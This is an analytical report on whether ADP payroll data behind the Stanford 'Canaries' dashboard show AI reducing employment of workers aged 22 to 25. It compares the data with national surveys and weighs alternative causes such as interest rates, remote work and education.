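Coverage is another argument for official statistics. ADP's employment report covers only the private sector, so it leaves out federal, state and local governments, which had about 22.7 million jobs in August 2025, or 14.2 percent of all payroll jobs, according to the Pew Research Center. Anna Paulson, who heads the Philadelphia Fed, argued in *Discussion Points on "Private Canaries"* (2026) that long, consistent records are especially valuable for spotting recessions, because recessions are rare. The dashboard's five years of data do not include one.

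Companies may also stop sharing their data or charge more for it, as the IMF's *Alternative Data and Monetary Policy* (2025) warns. In *The Importance of Private Sector Data to Federal Statistics* (2023), Greig lists unpredictable release schedules and opaque methods among the drawbacks of private data, even though she works for a company that supplies it. ADP did not publish its employment report for two months in 2022.

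Official statistics have also become less secure. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that President Trump fired the head of the BLS and that a third of the bureau's senior leaders have left. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, has set up a task force to improve the quality and timeliness of economic data. Payroll data would be a poor replacement for a weakened BLS, because ADP uses government figures to correct its estimates, which would get worse if those figures did.

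Neither Daly nor Paulson saw a reason to choose between private and official data. Daly said the final versions of the ADP and BLS series have a correlation of 0.98, so private data add little about long-run trends. She also noted that BLS revisions have been getting smaller. Private data are most useful when conditions change quickly or when official statistics don't record the group in question, such as young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

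### What only surveys can supply

Payroll records cover only people on a payroll. A computer science graduate who applies for 200 jobs and gets none never appears in ADP's data. The CPS would count her as unemployed and distinguish her from a classmate who went to graduate school and isn't looking for work. ADP's data would show only that firms hired two fewer young developers.

The CPS also can't measure unemployment by occupation for people who have never worked. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) calculates it from the last occupation that people report, and a graduate who has never had a job has none. The people most likely to suffer from a fall in entry-level hiring therefore count toward youth unemployment, but not toward unemployment among software developers.

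Surveys also record each person's education, which the payroll data lack. This gap is serious because exposed occupations employ many graduates. *Advancing AI Capabilities* ranks occupations by how much their exposure has risen as AI has improved. The share of workers with a bachelor's degree is 11 percent in the bottom quarter and 63 percent in the top quarter. Without knowing who has a degree, researchers can't easily tell a problem for young people in exposed jobs from a problem for young graduates in general.

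The CPS also covers hours and part-time work, and it includes the self-employed. A young designer who freelances after failing to find a permanent job is still working but may not appear on any employer's payroll.

Job search is harder to measure, even with a very large private dataset. Macaluso describes one with more than 130 million applications from a single online job platform. If a person stops applying there, the data don't show whether that person found work, gave up or moved to another site, which a survey interviewer could find out by asking.

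Surveys can supply information on AI use, which ADP's records lack. The Census Bureau's survey may show that an accounting firm uses AI, but not how old its new accountants are.

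## Whom the sample misses and whether national data show the same gap

The Canaries sample differs from the US workforce in its employers, industries and occupations. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison of young workers using national survey data from 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about a sixth of the gap in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services and disagree most in education, health care and public administration.

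### Three different populations

Figures described as "ADP data" can refer to three populations, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

| | All US clients of ADP | National Employment Report (NER) | Canaries sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | More than 26 million | More than 26 million, weighted to represent about 131 million private-sector employees | 4.6 million |
| Employers | More than 500,000 | More than 500,000 | 25,000 |
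| Weighted to match the country | No | Yes, by industry, state and employer size | No |
| Corrected for clients' faster growth | No | Yes | No |

In a press release on the NER, ADP (2025) calls its picture of the private labor market "representative," but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the Canaries sample represents neither the US labor market nor ADP's clients as a whole. Most published comparisons with national data use the paper's sample, so they apply only approximately to the dashboard.

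### Who is missing and who is over-represented

Payroll records cover employees, so they leave out freelancers, independent contractors and most other self-employed people. If a publisher replaces two young editors with freelancers, the sample loses both, even if the freelancers are the same two people. The sample also misses employees whose employer runs its own payroll or uses one of ADP's competitors.

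Small employers are underrepresented among ADP's clients, and more so in the Canaries sample. In March 2025, employers with fewer than 50 people had 32.4 percent of the active employees in ADP's records, compared with 43.9 percent of employment in the QCEW, the near-complete government count. Brynjolfsson points out that ADP covers small employers better than the government's monthly employer survey, where they make up less than 3 percent of the sample. However, that survey is weighted so that a few small employers represent many, and the Canaries sample is not weighted. The Canaries sample also excludes new firms because of the five-year rule. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that very few firms in it have under ten employees, although most US firms are that small.

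Manufacturing makes up 9 percent of ADP's payroll accounts but only 3.5 percent of establishments in the QCEW. It employs 23 percent of workers in the paper's sample, compared with roughly a tenth of private-sector workers nationally. Wholesale trade is also over-represented. Retail, hotels and restaurants are under-represented, partly because the paper counts only full-time workers. Retail makes up 6 percent of the sample, and leisure and hospitality 4 percent. The researchers call the sample "broadly representative" of the industry distribution, which seems generous given that manufacturing's share of workers is more than twice the national figure.

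Construction, for example, is underrepresented among ADP's clients and even more so in the paper's sample. It employs 6.1 percent of private-sector workers in the QCEW, 4.6 percent of the workers at ADP's clients and 2.6 percent of those in the paper's sample.

Public administration, which includes city governments, courts and police departments, makes up 1.5 percent of employment in the paper's sample, or roughly 50,000 to 75,000 people. The sample may contain more government employees than that, because the industry classification counts public schools and hospitals as education and health care. The NER excludes government. The lab's description of the dashboard does not give a figure for government workers.

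The sample also has a higher share of workers in AI-exposed occupations than either national household survey, for both men and women. This matters little when comparing growth rates between exposed and less-exposed occupations, but a lot when combining them. In the paper's sample, 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed quintiles, and total employment in this age group fell by about 2 percent. Suppose the national share were 45 percent and both groups changed at the same rates as in the sample:

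45% × −11% + 55% × 10% = +0.6%

Total youth employment would then have risen slightly, so the small decline in the sample is weak evidence that fewer young people are working nationally.

Location could also affect the size of the decline. ADP's clients are concentrated in the Northeast, and Federal Reserve economists found the same tendency in 2016 records (Cajner, Crane and colleagues, 2018, *Using Payroll Processor Microdata to Measure Aggregate Labor Market Activity*). Since November 2022, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile has fallen by about 21 percent in the West, 13 percent in the Northeast, 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South. A sample with too few southern employers would overstate the national decline, though employment of these workers fell in every region.

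### How ADP makes its jobs report match the country

ADP corrects the NER for several of these problems. It does so in four steps:

1. It compares each employer's headcount with the same employer's headcount a week earlier. According to Tim Decker, in *Bias in data*, who leads the report's design, a manufacturer with 100 workers that signs up with ADP does not count as 100 new jobs. Its later hiring and firing counts for as long as it remains a client.
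2. It sorts employment into cells by industry, state and employer size, and weights each cell to match the QCEW.
3. It compares the growth of its clients with growth in the QCEW and adjusts for the difference.
4. It carries the adjustment into recent months, which the QCEW does not yet cover, and revises it once a year when new data arrive.

The second step uses employer size, industry and state. With the published shares by employer size alone, a worker at an employer with fewer than 50 people would get a weight of 43.9 / 32.4, or about 1.35, and a worker at a larger employer would get 56.1 / 67.6, or about 0.83. If employment grew by 1 percent at small employers and 3 percent at larger ones, ADP's records would show growth of 2.4 percent unweighted and 2.1 percent weighted.

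For the third step, ADP fits a straight line for each calendar year:

y = mx + b

Here x is ADP's uncorrected employment series, y is the corrected one, and m and b are the values that bring the series closest to the QCEW in that year. Suppose employment at ADP's clients in some industry grows from 100 to 103 in a year when the QCEW grows from 100 to 101. The line through these points has m = 1/3 and b = 66.7, so an uncorrected mid-year value of 101.5 becomes 100.5. ADP fits a separate line for each year because a single line for all years since 2010 fits some of them badly.

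In its January 2026 report, ADP Research moved the benchmark forward to March 2025 and changed how it corrects for growth. Ryan Decker (2025), a Federal Reserve economist who co-wrote the 2018 paper, warns in a slide presentation that bias adjustments heavily influence the totals that private companies publish.

After these steps, it is reasonable to call the NER representative of private employment by industry, state and employer size, largely because ADP adjusts it to match on those characteristics. The Canaries sample has neither the weights nor the growth correction, so the same claim can't be made for it.

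### When faster-growing firms distort the gap

Tim Decker compares manufacturing employment at ADP's clients with the QCEW from 2010 to 2023. The two rise and fall in very similar ways, but employment grows far more at ADP's clients. Brynjolfsson suggests that companies that outsource their payroll are probably more profitable than those that don't. The Canaries sample then keeps only the clients that lasted five years, which excludes the ones that failed.

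This growth bias affects the gap only if its strength differs between exposed and less-exposed jobs. In a made-up example, national employment of young workers has fallen by 10 percent in exposed jobs and stayed flat in less-exposed ones.

| | Exposed jobs | Less-exposed jobs | Kept-pace shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | −10% | 0% | 10% |
| Sample with 5% extra growth in both groups | −5.5% | +5% | 10% |
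| Sample with 2% extra growth in exposed jobs and 10% in less-exposed jobs | −8.2% | +10% | 17% |

If exposed and less-exposed jobs get the same percentage boost, the shortfall stays the same, although the sample understates the fall in exposed jobs. The sample overstates the shortfall if less-exposed jobs get a bigger boost, and understates it if exposed jobs do.

The bias could plausibly be stronger in work less exposed to AI. Restaurants and building firms fail often, so a rule that keeps only surviving firms may remove more job losses there than among banks or insurers. But many technology startups fail too.

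The paper's checks with different sets of firms barely change the gap, but they compare ADP clients only with other ADP clients, so they would miss a bias that all the clients share. The within-firm regression, which removes growth common to all jobs at a firm, gives a much smaller gap for the most exposed quintile. This could reflect a growth bias that differs between kinds of firms, though other explanations are possible. A better test is to make the same comparison in data from outside ADP.

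### The same comparison in the American Community Survey

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made that comparison with the American Community Survey (ACS), using the same exposure groups. Because the ACS is annual, they averaged ADP's monthly figures over each year. They then measured how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed quintile, and subtracted the growth in the least exposed quintile.

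The gap was 2.2 percentage points in the ACS (−0.022) and 13.2 in the ADP sample (−0.132). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ACS runs from −0.055 to +0.011. It includes zero, so the survey alone doesn't establish a national gap in those years. The whole interval is also far from the ADP estimate, so sampling error in the ACS cannot explain the difference.

The absence of self-employed workers from the ADP data can't explain the gap either. To make the ACS workers more like ADP's, the researchers removed the armed forces, unpaid family workers, the self-employed and part-time workers one after another. The gap hardly changed, ending at 1.9 points.

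For this restricted comparison, the table gives the change in young workers' employment in each sector from 2022 to 2024, with the gap in percentage points.

| Sector | Least exposed, ACS | Least exposed, ADP | Most exposed, ACS | Most exposed, ADP | Gap, ACS | Gap, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | +13.3% | +17.0% | −8.0% | −6.1% | −21.3 | −23.1 |
| Goods-producing | −3.5% | +11.3% | +2.2% | +7.5% | +5.7 | −3.7 |
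| Trade, transportation and utilities | −0.6% | +15.1% | −5.5% | +4.1% | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | −11.9% | +14.6% | +12.6% | +7.3% | +24.5 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | +7.4% | +12.5% | +6.0% | +4.5% | −1.5 | −8.0 |

In professional, information and financial services, the ADP and ACS data nearly match. The ACS estimate of the gap is imprecise, with an interval from −35 to −7 points, partly because few people in these industries do the least exposed work. The estimated 8 percent decline in the most exposed quintile is more precise, with an interval from 4 to 12 percent. This is the best evidence from a national survey that the ADP pattern is real in office-based industries.

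In education, health care and public administration, the gap runs in opposite directions in the ADP and ACS data. The ADP estimate is also just outside the ACS interval for goods-producing industries, but inside it for the other three sectors.

The ADP sample and the ACS differ most on how fast young workers' employment grew in the least exposed jobs, and less on what happened in the most exposed ones. Between 2022 and 2024, their employment in the least exposed jobs grew by 11 to 17 percent in every ADP sector, so overall growth must also be in that range. In the ACS, employment in these jobs grew by 0.1 percent. Subtracting the overall 13.2-point gap between the least and most exposed quintiles implies that employment in the most exposed quintile changed by between −2 and +4 percent in the ADP sample, compared with −1.8 percent in the ACS.

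We would expect this pattern if growth bias were stronger in less-exposed work. Young people may also have moved from employers outside the sample to ADP's clients, which would raise employment at the clients without raising the national total. In exposed jobs, workers could be moving from ADP's clients to firms outside the sample, and the researchers are particularly concerned that changes in their sample might reflect such moves.

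The ACS can show changes in employment that did not happen, because each respondent's weight, the number of people they represent, depends on the Census Bureau's population estimates. The bureau revised those estimates for 2024, mainly because it had improved its method for estimating immigration. If 100 respondents each represent 100 people in one year and 96 in the next, the survey shows a 4 percent fall in employment even if they all kept their jobs. An equal drop in everyone's weight would not affect the gap, but average weights fell further in the least exposed quintile than in the most exposed. The revision had the most effect on people living in a home that somebody else owns or rents, such as adults living with their parents, and they make up 73 percent of young workers in the least exposed quintile and 62 percent in the most exposed.

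Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also counted respondents without weights. In the restricted comparison, this raises the gap from 1.9 to 4.2 points. In education, health care and public administration, it turns the 12 percent fall in the least exposed jobs into a rise of about 5 percent. The gap there shrinks from +24.5 to +11.2 points but still has the opposite sign from ADP's. Unweighted counts are only a diagnostic, because they also change when the bureau interviews more people or more people respond.

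This adjustment reduces the difference between the sources from 11 points to about 9. Industry mix probably explains only a small part of the difference. Professional, information and financial services account for 34 percent of young employment in the ADP sample and 22 percent in the ACS. Weighting ADP's five sector gaps by the sample's own employment shares gives an average gap of about 12.6 points, while weighting them by the ACS shares gives about 10.9. This calculation is rough because exposed and less-exposed jobs are spread differently across sectors, but it suggests that most of the difference between the sources arises within industries.

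The kind of employer may matter more. Public schools and government agencies employ many of the young people in education, health care and public administration nationally, while ADP's sample may consist mostly of private employers. If school districts hired more young staff for exposed jobs after the pandemic, the increase would appear in the ACS but mostly not in ADP's data. The paper does not test this explanation.

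Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap appears specific to the ADP sample but that its direction is consistent with national data. The first claim is well supported. The second is convincing for office-based industries, but for the whole workforce it relies on ACS estimates that are close to zero. The comparison also stops in 2024, so it does not cover the later growth of the ADP gap from 13 to about 20 points by mid-2026.

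### What the monthly survey and other studies add

Each month between 2021 and mid-2026, the Current Population Survey (CPS) sample of workers aged 22 to 25 included only 23 to 48 software developers, 30 to 63 customer service representatives and 17 to 41 home health aides. Estimated employment in these groups often changes by 20 percent or more from one month to the next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar volatility when they grouped young workers by quintile of AI exposure, and they treat the CPS as too noisy to confirm or contradict their results.

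That is fair for the monthly figures. But an estimate that pools a year of surveys and uses two broad exposure groups should be precise enough to detect a gap of 20 points, and the paper does not give one.

Work by two groups of researchers is often cited against the Canaries findings. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of that work, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, found little relationship in the CPS between AI exposure and changes in total employment. A follow-up that allowed for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations reached the same conclusion. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found no effect on the labor market as a whole.

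These results mostly agree with the payroll data, in which the difference across all ages is small enough for a national survey to miss. The two studies are good evidence against widespread job losses, but they provide much less evidence about workers aged 22 to 25.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, come closer to the group in question by using the CPS to study recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They found that these graduates' unemployment rate was no higher than earlier summers would suggest, and that it had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

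This result makes a sudden collapse in graduate employment unlikely, but it is compatible with a gap between occupations. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a warehouse counts as employed in the CPS and can still widen the gap in the payroll data.

The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) provides some evidence of such moves. It reports that for new graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent. Part of this came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. These figures are based on college major rather than occupation, so they can't be compared directly with the 19 percent shortfall.

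The strongest national support comes from Lee Tucker's 2026 study of the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which include the small and new firms that the Canaries sample leaves out. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Tucker found that hiring of early-career workers fell immediately after ChatGPT's release in the more exposed combinations of industry and state. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the changes came through less hiring, as in their own data, and that the rate at which young workers aged out of the group did not change.

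Measuring exposure by industry, as Tucker did, should make any gap look smaller. At the paper's growth rates of −11 percent in exposed jobs and +10 percent in less-exposed ones, youth employment would fall by 4.7 percent in an industry where 70 percent of young workers have exposed jobs and grow by 1.6 percent in one where 40 percent do. The 21-point gap between occupations would shrink to about 6 points between industries. Tucker's study can therefore support the direction of the ADP result but cannot confirm its size. After adjustment, some of the trends Tucker found may have begun before ChatGPT, so their timing is less certain than the raw pattern.

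Not every industry-level study agrees. The lab also cites Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, who used US data through 2024 and found that employment rose more in sectors with greater exposure to AI. But they looked at total employment, so growth among older workers could outweigh a decline among the young.

### Who can check the data and what reweighting could change

The Stanford team uses ADP's payroll records under an agreement with the company, and Federal Reserve economists have also worked with ADP records. ADP also supports the Stanford Digital Economy Lab through its corporate affiliate program and sponsors a separate research project there. The Stanford team therefore has a continuing relationship with the company that supplies its data, though this is not evidence of interference.

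Outsiders can use the dashboard's downloadable results to regroup the occupations or try a different exposure score. They can also repeat the national half of the comparison, since ACS records are public. They cannot check whether ADP coded job titles correctly, whether a few large employers account for most of the decline, or how the result would change under a different rule for choosing firms.

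Ryan Decker would prefer private companies to give the Bureau of Labor Statistics their establishment-level records rather than publish totals. The bureau could then combine sources itself and measure how far they overlap, which is currently unknown. Tim Decker writes that the bureau's QCEW has historically received roughly 40 percent of its data through companies like ADP, though these filings don't contain the ages and occupations needed to study AI.

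The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to expand and reweight its sample but has not published a method. Weights for industry, state and employer size would reduce the influence of factories and large companies. The rough calculation above suggests that industry weights alone would lower the 2022 to 2024 gap by only 1 or 2 points. Weights also cannot make up for employers that are almost absent from the sample. If 20 workers in the sample have to represent 50,000, each counts as 2,500, and a single resignation noticeably changes the total.

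Expanding the sample could therefore matter more than reweighting it. If the lab compared each employer with itself from one period to the next, as the NER does, it could include firms with less than five years of history without mistaking new clients for new jobs. The lab would still miss jobs created when firms open and jobs lost when they close. It could also adjust young workers' employment in each industry to match the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which record age. This would correct for ADP's clients hiring young people faster than other employers in the same industry, but not for any difference in that gap between occupations, such as programmers and receptionists.

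## How much of the gap can be put down to AI

AI probably accounts for part of the employment gap among young workers, but ADP's payroll records can't show how much. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 at firms present in the data since 2018 fell by 17.9 percentage points in the quintile of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed quintile. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for differences between occupations in interest rate sensitivity, remote work and education, the relative fall is 8.0 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Most of that reduction comes from adjusting for education, and economists can reasonably disagree about whether to do so.

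### Why the payroll data cannot settle it

ADP's records don't show which employers use AI. A law firm that cut staff after giving its document review to a chatbot would look the same in the data as one that cut staff after losing its biggest client.

Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. People in them tend to earn more, and more have degrees and more can work from home. Anything that made employers less willing to hire young people for such jobs after 2022 would produce a gap between exposed and less-exposed occupations. Much of the research on AI and hiring relies on this kind of comparison, and Brookings considers the results inconclusive so far in *Research on AI and the labor market*.

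Employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs has grown, so these occupations are unlikely to be simply in decline. That growth is much weaker evidence against explanations that apply mainly to beginners, such as poor schooling during the pandemic or the difficulty of training someone over video calls.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several explanations for the gap with a regression for each age group. They calculate how much employment in each occupation changed between November 2022 and June 2026, then compare the average change in each exposure quintile with the change in the least exposed, giving larger occupations more weight. To test an explanation, they add a control for it, which in effect compares occupations that are alike in that respect. If remote work caused the whole gap, exposed and less-exposed occupations with the same amount of remote work should have had the same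 average change in employment.

The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile, in percentage points relative to the least exposed. The 95 percent margins of error are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Control | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 ± 7.1 | −19.3 ± 6.5 |
| Interest rate sensitivity | −17.8 ± 8.0 | −17.4 ± 7.4 |
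| Remote work offered in job postings | −15.2 ± 9.0 | −18.5 ± 9.2 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 ± 7.8 | −17.1 ± 7.3 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 ± 10.4 | −5.9 ± 14.7 |
| Interest rates, remote job postings and college share together | −8.0 ± 11.2 | −5.1 ± 14.7 |

The researchers prefer the sample of firms present since 2018 because it lets them follow the same firms from before the pandemic. In that sample, the estimate with college share alone as a control is significant only at the looser 10 percent level. The controls lower the estimate from 17.9 points to a final 8.0 and make it less certain. The final estimate is compatible with no gap, but also with one as large as the original.

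### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, think the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases are a more likely cause of the gap than AI. The Fed raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, which they call "the sharpest monetary policy tightening cycle in four decades" (quoted in Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). When borrowing becomes expensive, companies put off expanding, and one easy way to save money is to hire fewer beginners.

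They argue mainly from timing, placing the turning point for AI-exposed workers months before ChatGPT came out. They also point out that almost half of the decline in the original Canaries paper had happened by June 2023, seven months after the release, and few companies could have reorganized their work around a chatbot that quickly.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the occupations most exposed to AI are mostly not the ones that react most to interest rates. They found a correlation of about −0.33 between AI exposure and another team's estimates of how employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but has little exposure to AI. They also split the occupations in half by rate sensitivity. In both halves, young workers in the most exposed jobs did worse than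 the average for their age.

As the table shows, adding interest rates as a control leaves the estimate almost unchanged. However, the rate-sensitivity estimates come from before 2020, mostly capture effects on goods-producing industries, and don't distinguish workers by age. A software company that depended on cheap investment money might have stopped hiring juniors in 2022 even if earlier rate rises had barely affected programmers, and this control would miss it.

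Later data are better evidence against interest rates as the main cause. Rates stopped rising in 2023 and later fell, yet the gap kept widening through mid-2026. Higher rates can affect hiring with a delay, but it is hard to see why the effect would still be growing three years later. Rate increases may well have caused much of the early decline, when hardly any employers had adopted generative AI, but they are a poor explanation for the decline in 2025 and 2026.

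### Technology companies and the hiring slowdown

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023. A tax change gave them another reason to cut back. From 2022, US companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research and software development in the year they paid for it, which made programmers more expensive to employ.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations by excluding computer occupations and technology firms from the data, using the firms present since 2021. The relative decline for young workers in the most exposed quintile is 19.3 points before any exclusions, 19.0 without computer occupations, and 16.6 without technology firms. Technology firms therefore account for less than 3 points of the decline, and the gap would still be large without any overhiring of programmers.

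A broader explanation is the general slowdown in hiring. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes how this hurts first-time job seekers, who depend on new vacancies, while people who already have jobs can stay in them. Since April 2023, the share of young adults with a job has fallen relative to the share among people in their prime working years.

This is a good explanation for why young people are struggling, but it doesn't by itself explain why those in occupations exposed to AI are doing worse than those in warehouses and hospitals. That gap also appears among occupations that don't require a degree.

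A weak labor market and AI can also both contribute to the gap. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, another analysis, from the St. Louis Fed, attributes nearly half of the rise in young people's unemployment rate in the bank's district to changes in AI job demand. The district covers all or part of seven states. Even there, the share of young people with jobs rose, because more of them joined the labor force.

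### Remote work

The economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that beginners make up a shrinking share of new hires in AI-exposed jobs. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of their work, remote work can explain this pattern. It spread suddenly during the pandemic, only about two years before ChatGPT, and in many of the occupations exposed to AI. Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners in particular because they learn a lot by watching colleagues and asking small questions. A manager whose team works from home may therefore prefer to hire someone who needs less help.

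The ADP data mostly don't support remote work as an explanation for the gap. Controlling for it lowers the estimated gap by 3 points at most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at jobs that can and can't be done from home. Bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks have high AI exposure but generally have to be at their workplace. Even among jobs that can't be done from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher.

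The researchers then repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis with ADP data. For each occupation in each state, they calculated the share of new hires who were young, and measured how this share changed since 2019 in occupations with more AI exposure or more remote work. The numbers below are the changes by 2025, in percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure.

| | Tested separately | Tested together |
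|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.06 | −1.52 |
| Remote work | −0.32 | +0.59 |

When the researchers test AI exposure and remote work together, the effect of AI exposure remains and the effect of remote work changes sign. Lambert and Schindler found instead that AI exposure stopped mattering once they accounted for remote work. They used online career profiles and job postings and identified junior workers by the seniority of the position, while the ADP analysis uses age. A 35-year-old who retrains as a programmer would count as junior in their data but not in ADP's.

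Starting in 2019 makes the AI explanation look a little stronger. In 2018, the estimate for AI exposure was already −0.43 when tested separately and −0.59 when tested together with remote work, about as low as in 2022. Measured from 2018, the declines by 2025 would be roughly 0.6 and 0.9 points, rather than the 1.1 and 1.5 points measured from 2019.

Remote work therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause of the gap at ADP's clients, though the disagreement between the two datasets remains unexplained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that companies that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, remote work could have reduced junior hiring partly by making companies more likely to adopt AI.

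### Education: another cause, or how AI works

College share is the only control that greatly reduces the gap, cutting it from 17.9 to 9.1 points. How to interpret this drop depends on why occupations with many graduates have done badly.

Something unrelated to AI may have hurt young graduates. People who were 22 to 25 in 2026 spent part of high school or college in the pandemic, and many of them learned less as a result. If employers have noticed, they may hire fewer graduates for every kind of job, whether or not AI can do it. Education would then be a confounder, meaning a separate cause that is correlated with AI exposure. It would be right to control for it, and the estimate of 9.1 points would be the better one.

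The other possibility is that AI hurts graduates because it is good at what they learned in college. A new accountant knows the accounting rules but has little experience, and a language model can supply the rules too. An occupation's college share would then partly measure how much of its work AI can do. Controlling for that share would remove some of the effect the researchers are trying to measure, so 17.9 points would be closer to the truth.

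Brynjolfsson and colleagues split occupations by the share of workers with degrees. In occupations where at least 70 percent have degrees, young workers' employment has fallen overall and AI exposure makes little difference, which favors a general problem for graduates. In occupations where at most 30 percent have degrees, employment has grown in the least exposed jobs and fallen in the most exposed, and this difference appears among workers up to age 30. Pandemic schooling is unlikely to explain it, since schooling should matter less in jobs that few graduates do. AI and a general problem for graduates probably each explain part of the gap.

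The size of the drop from 17.9 to 9.1 also depends on which occupations serve as the comparison. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has a college share above 35 percent, so it contains almost nothing that resembles an accountant or a software developer in education. The middle quintile, which includes nurses and teachers, is a better match. The published estimates also allow a comparison between the most exposed quintile and the middle one:

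| Control | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.6 | −19.3 |
| College share | −14.0 | −15.5 |
| Interest rates, remote job postings and college share together | −13.6 | −13.8 |

Measured this way, education accounts for only 3 or 4 points of the gap. The researchers do not report margins of error for this comparison, and hospitals and schools had their own reasons to hire after the pandemic. Still, degrees seem to explain less of the gap than the drop to 9.1 points implies.

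### Codified and tacit knowledge

If AI works through education, it should most hurt young people in jobs that depend on codified rather than tacit knowledge. In the main text of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they based their scores for both kinds of knowledge mainly on the education and experience a job requires, but in the appendix they describe a different method, in which an AI model scored the jobs.

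The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini the descriptions of 7,514 ADP job titles and asked it to rate each from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge, and separately for tacit knowledge. The instructions listed mathematics, law and programming as examples of codified knowledge, and negotiation, mechanical work and coaching as examples of tacit knowledge. They then averaged the ratings for each occupation and sorted the occupations into four groups by whether they scored above or below average on each kind of knowledge.

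The link between high codified scores and slow employment growth for young workers is no longer statistically significant after the researchers control for college share. This is unsurprising, because they told the model that codified knowledge is the kind people acquire through formal education. The scores therefore can't show whether AI or something else has hurt graduates.

The link between high tacit scores and faster growth for older workers remains after that control, but AI is not necessarily the reason, because employers also tend to keep experienced workers when they are hiring few new ones.

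### The decline before ChatGPT

The gap between exposed and less-exposed jobs was already changing before ChatGPT. Economists call this a pre-trend, and it weakens any claim that an event caused a change, because the change might have happened anyway. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) makes this case, and three of the five researchers have positions at the Stanford lab that runs the dashboard.

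Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a pre-trend in ADP's records too. The table shows employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile relative to the least exposed, with the average for 2018 and 2019 set to zero. The yearly rates are calculated from the table's rounded figures.

| Date | Relative position, in points | Change per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 | – |
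| Mid-2020 | +13 | – |
| November 2022 | About 0 | −5.4 |
| June 2026 | −17 | −4.7 |

The 2020 rise in the relative position of exposed jobs probably had more to do with the collapse of other work than with a boom in those jobs. Hiring fell sharply in the pandemic, but less in exposed occupations. Analysts, unlike hotel cleaners, could work from home. The relative position of exposed jobs has since fallen by about 30 points, but 13 of those points only reversed the earlier rise.

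Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal cannot explain the other 17 points. If the labor market were just recovering from the pandemic, the decline should have stopped when exposed jobs reached their old position in late 2022. Instead, it continued for more than three years. This is a good argument, but it assumes that the position in 2018 and 2019 was normal, and two years is a short period to judge from.

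The yearly rates give less support to the AI explanation, because exposed jobs lost about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release. The pandemic rebound could have ended just as AI began to have an effect, but that would be quite a coincidence. The alternative is a single cause at work throughout, such as remote work or a longer-term move away from hiring beginners for office jobs. The researchers say the continued decline points to lasting changes that affect young workers, and they list AI, remote work and pandemic schooling as possible causes.

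In their February 2026 follow-up, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded part of the timing argument, because the relative decline within firms became significant only in 2024.

A start in 2024 is more plausible for AI than one in November 2022, since companies need time to buy a new technology and change how they work. A 2024 start would also mean that some of the headline gap, which starts in November 2022, has nothing to do with AI. But the 2024 date comes from a version of the analysis in which the within-firm gap had grown to about 16 percent by October 2025, and most of that gap disappeared after the researchers improved the data.

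### Comparing jobs at the same firm

The within-firm regression is the researchers' strictest test because it controls for anything that affects all of an employer's young workers equally, including a rise in borrowing costs.

The result depends on which firms the researchers include. Every version in the table requires a firm to have some young workers in every month and some in each exposure quintile, but the stricter versions require more of them. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages at this size, and compare June 2026 with November 2022.

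| Firms included | Second-most exposed quintile | Most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| At least one young worker each month | −11 | −7 |
| At least ten each month, low minimum per quintile | −11 | −7, less precise |
| At least ten each month, medium minimum per quintile | −12 | −6, not significant |
| At least ten each month, high minimum per quintile | −13 | −5, not significant |

The decline in the second-most exposed quintile is fairly stable. In the most exposed quintile it is at most 7 percent, compared with about 19 points when the researchers ignore which firm people work for. Much of the headline gap seems to come from differences between firms. Firms that employ many young people in exposed jobs have shrunk or grown more slowly than those that employ young people in other jobs.

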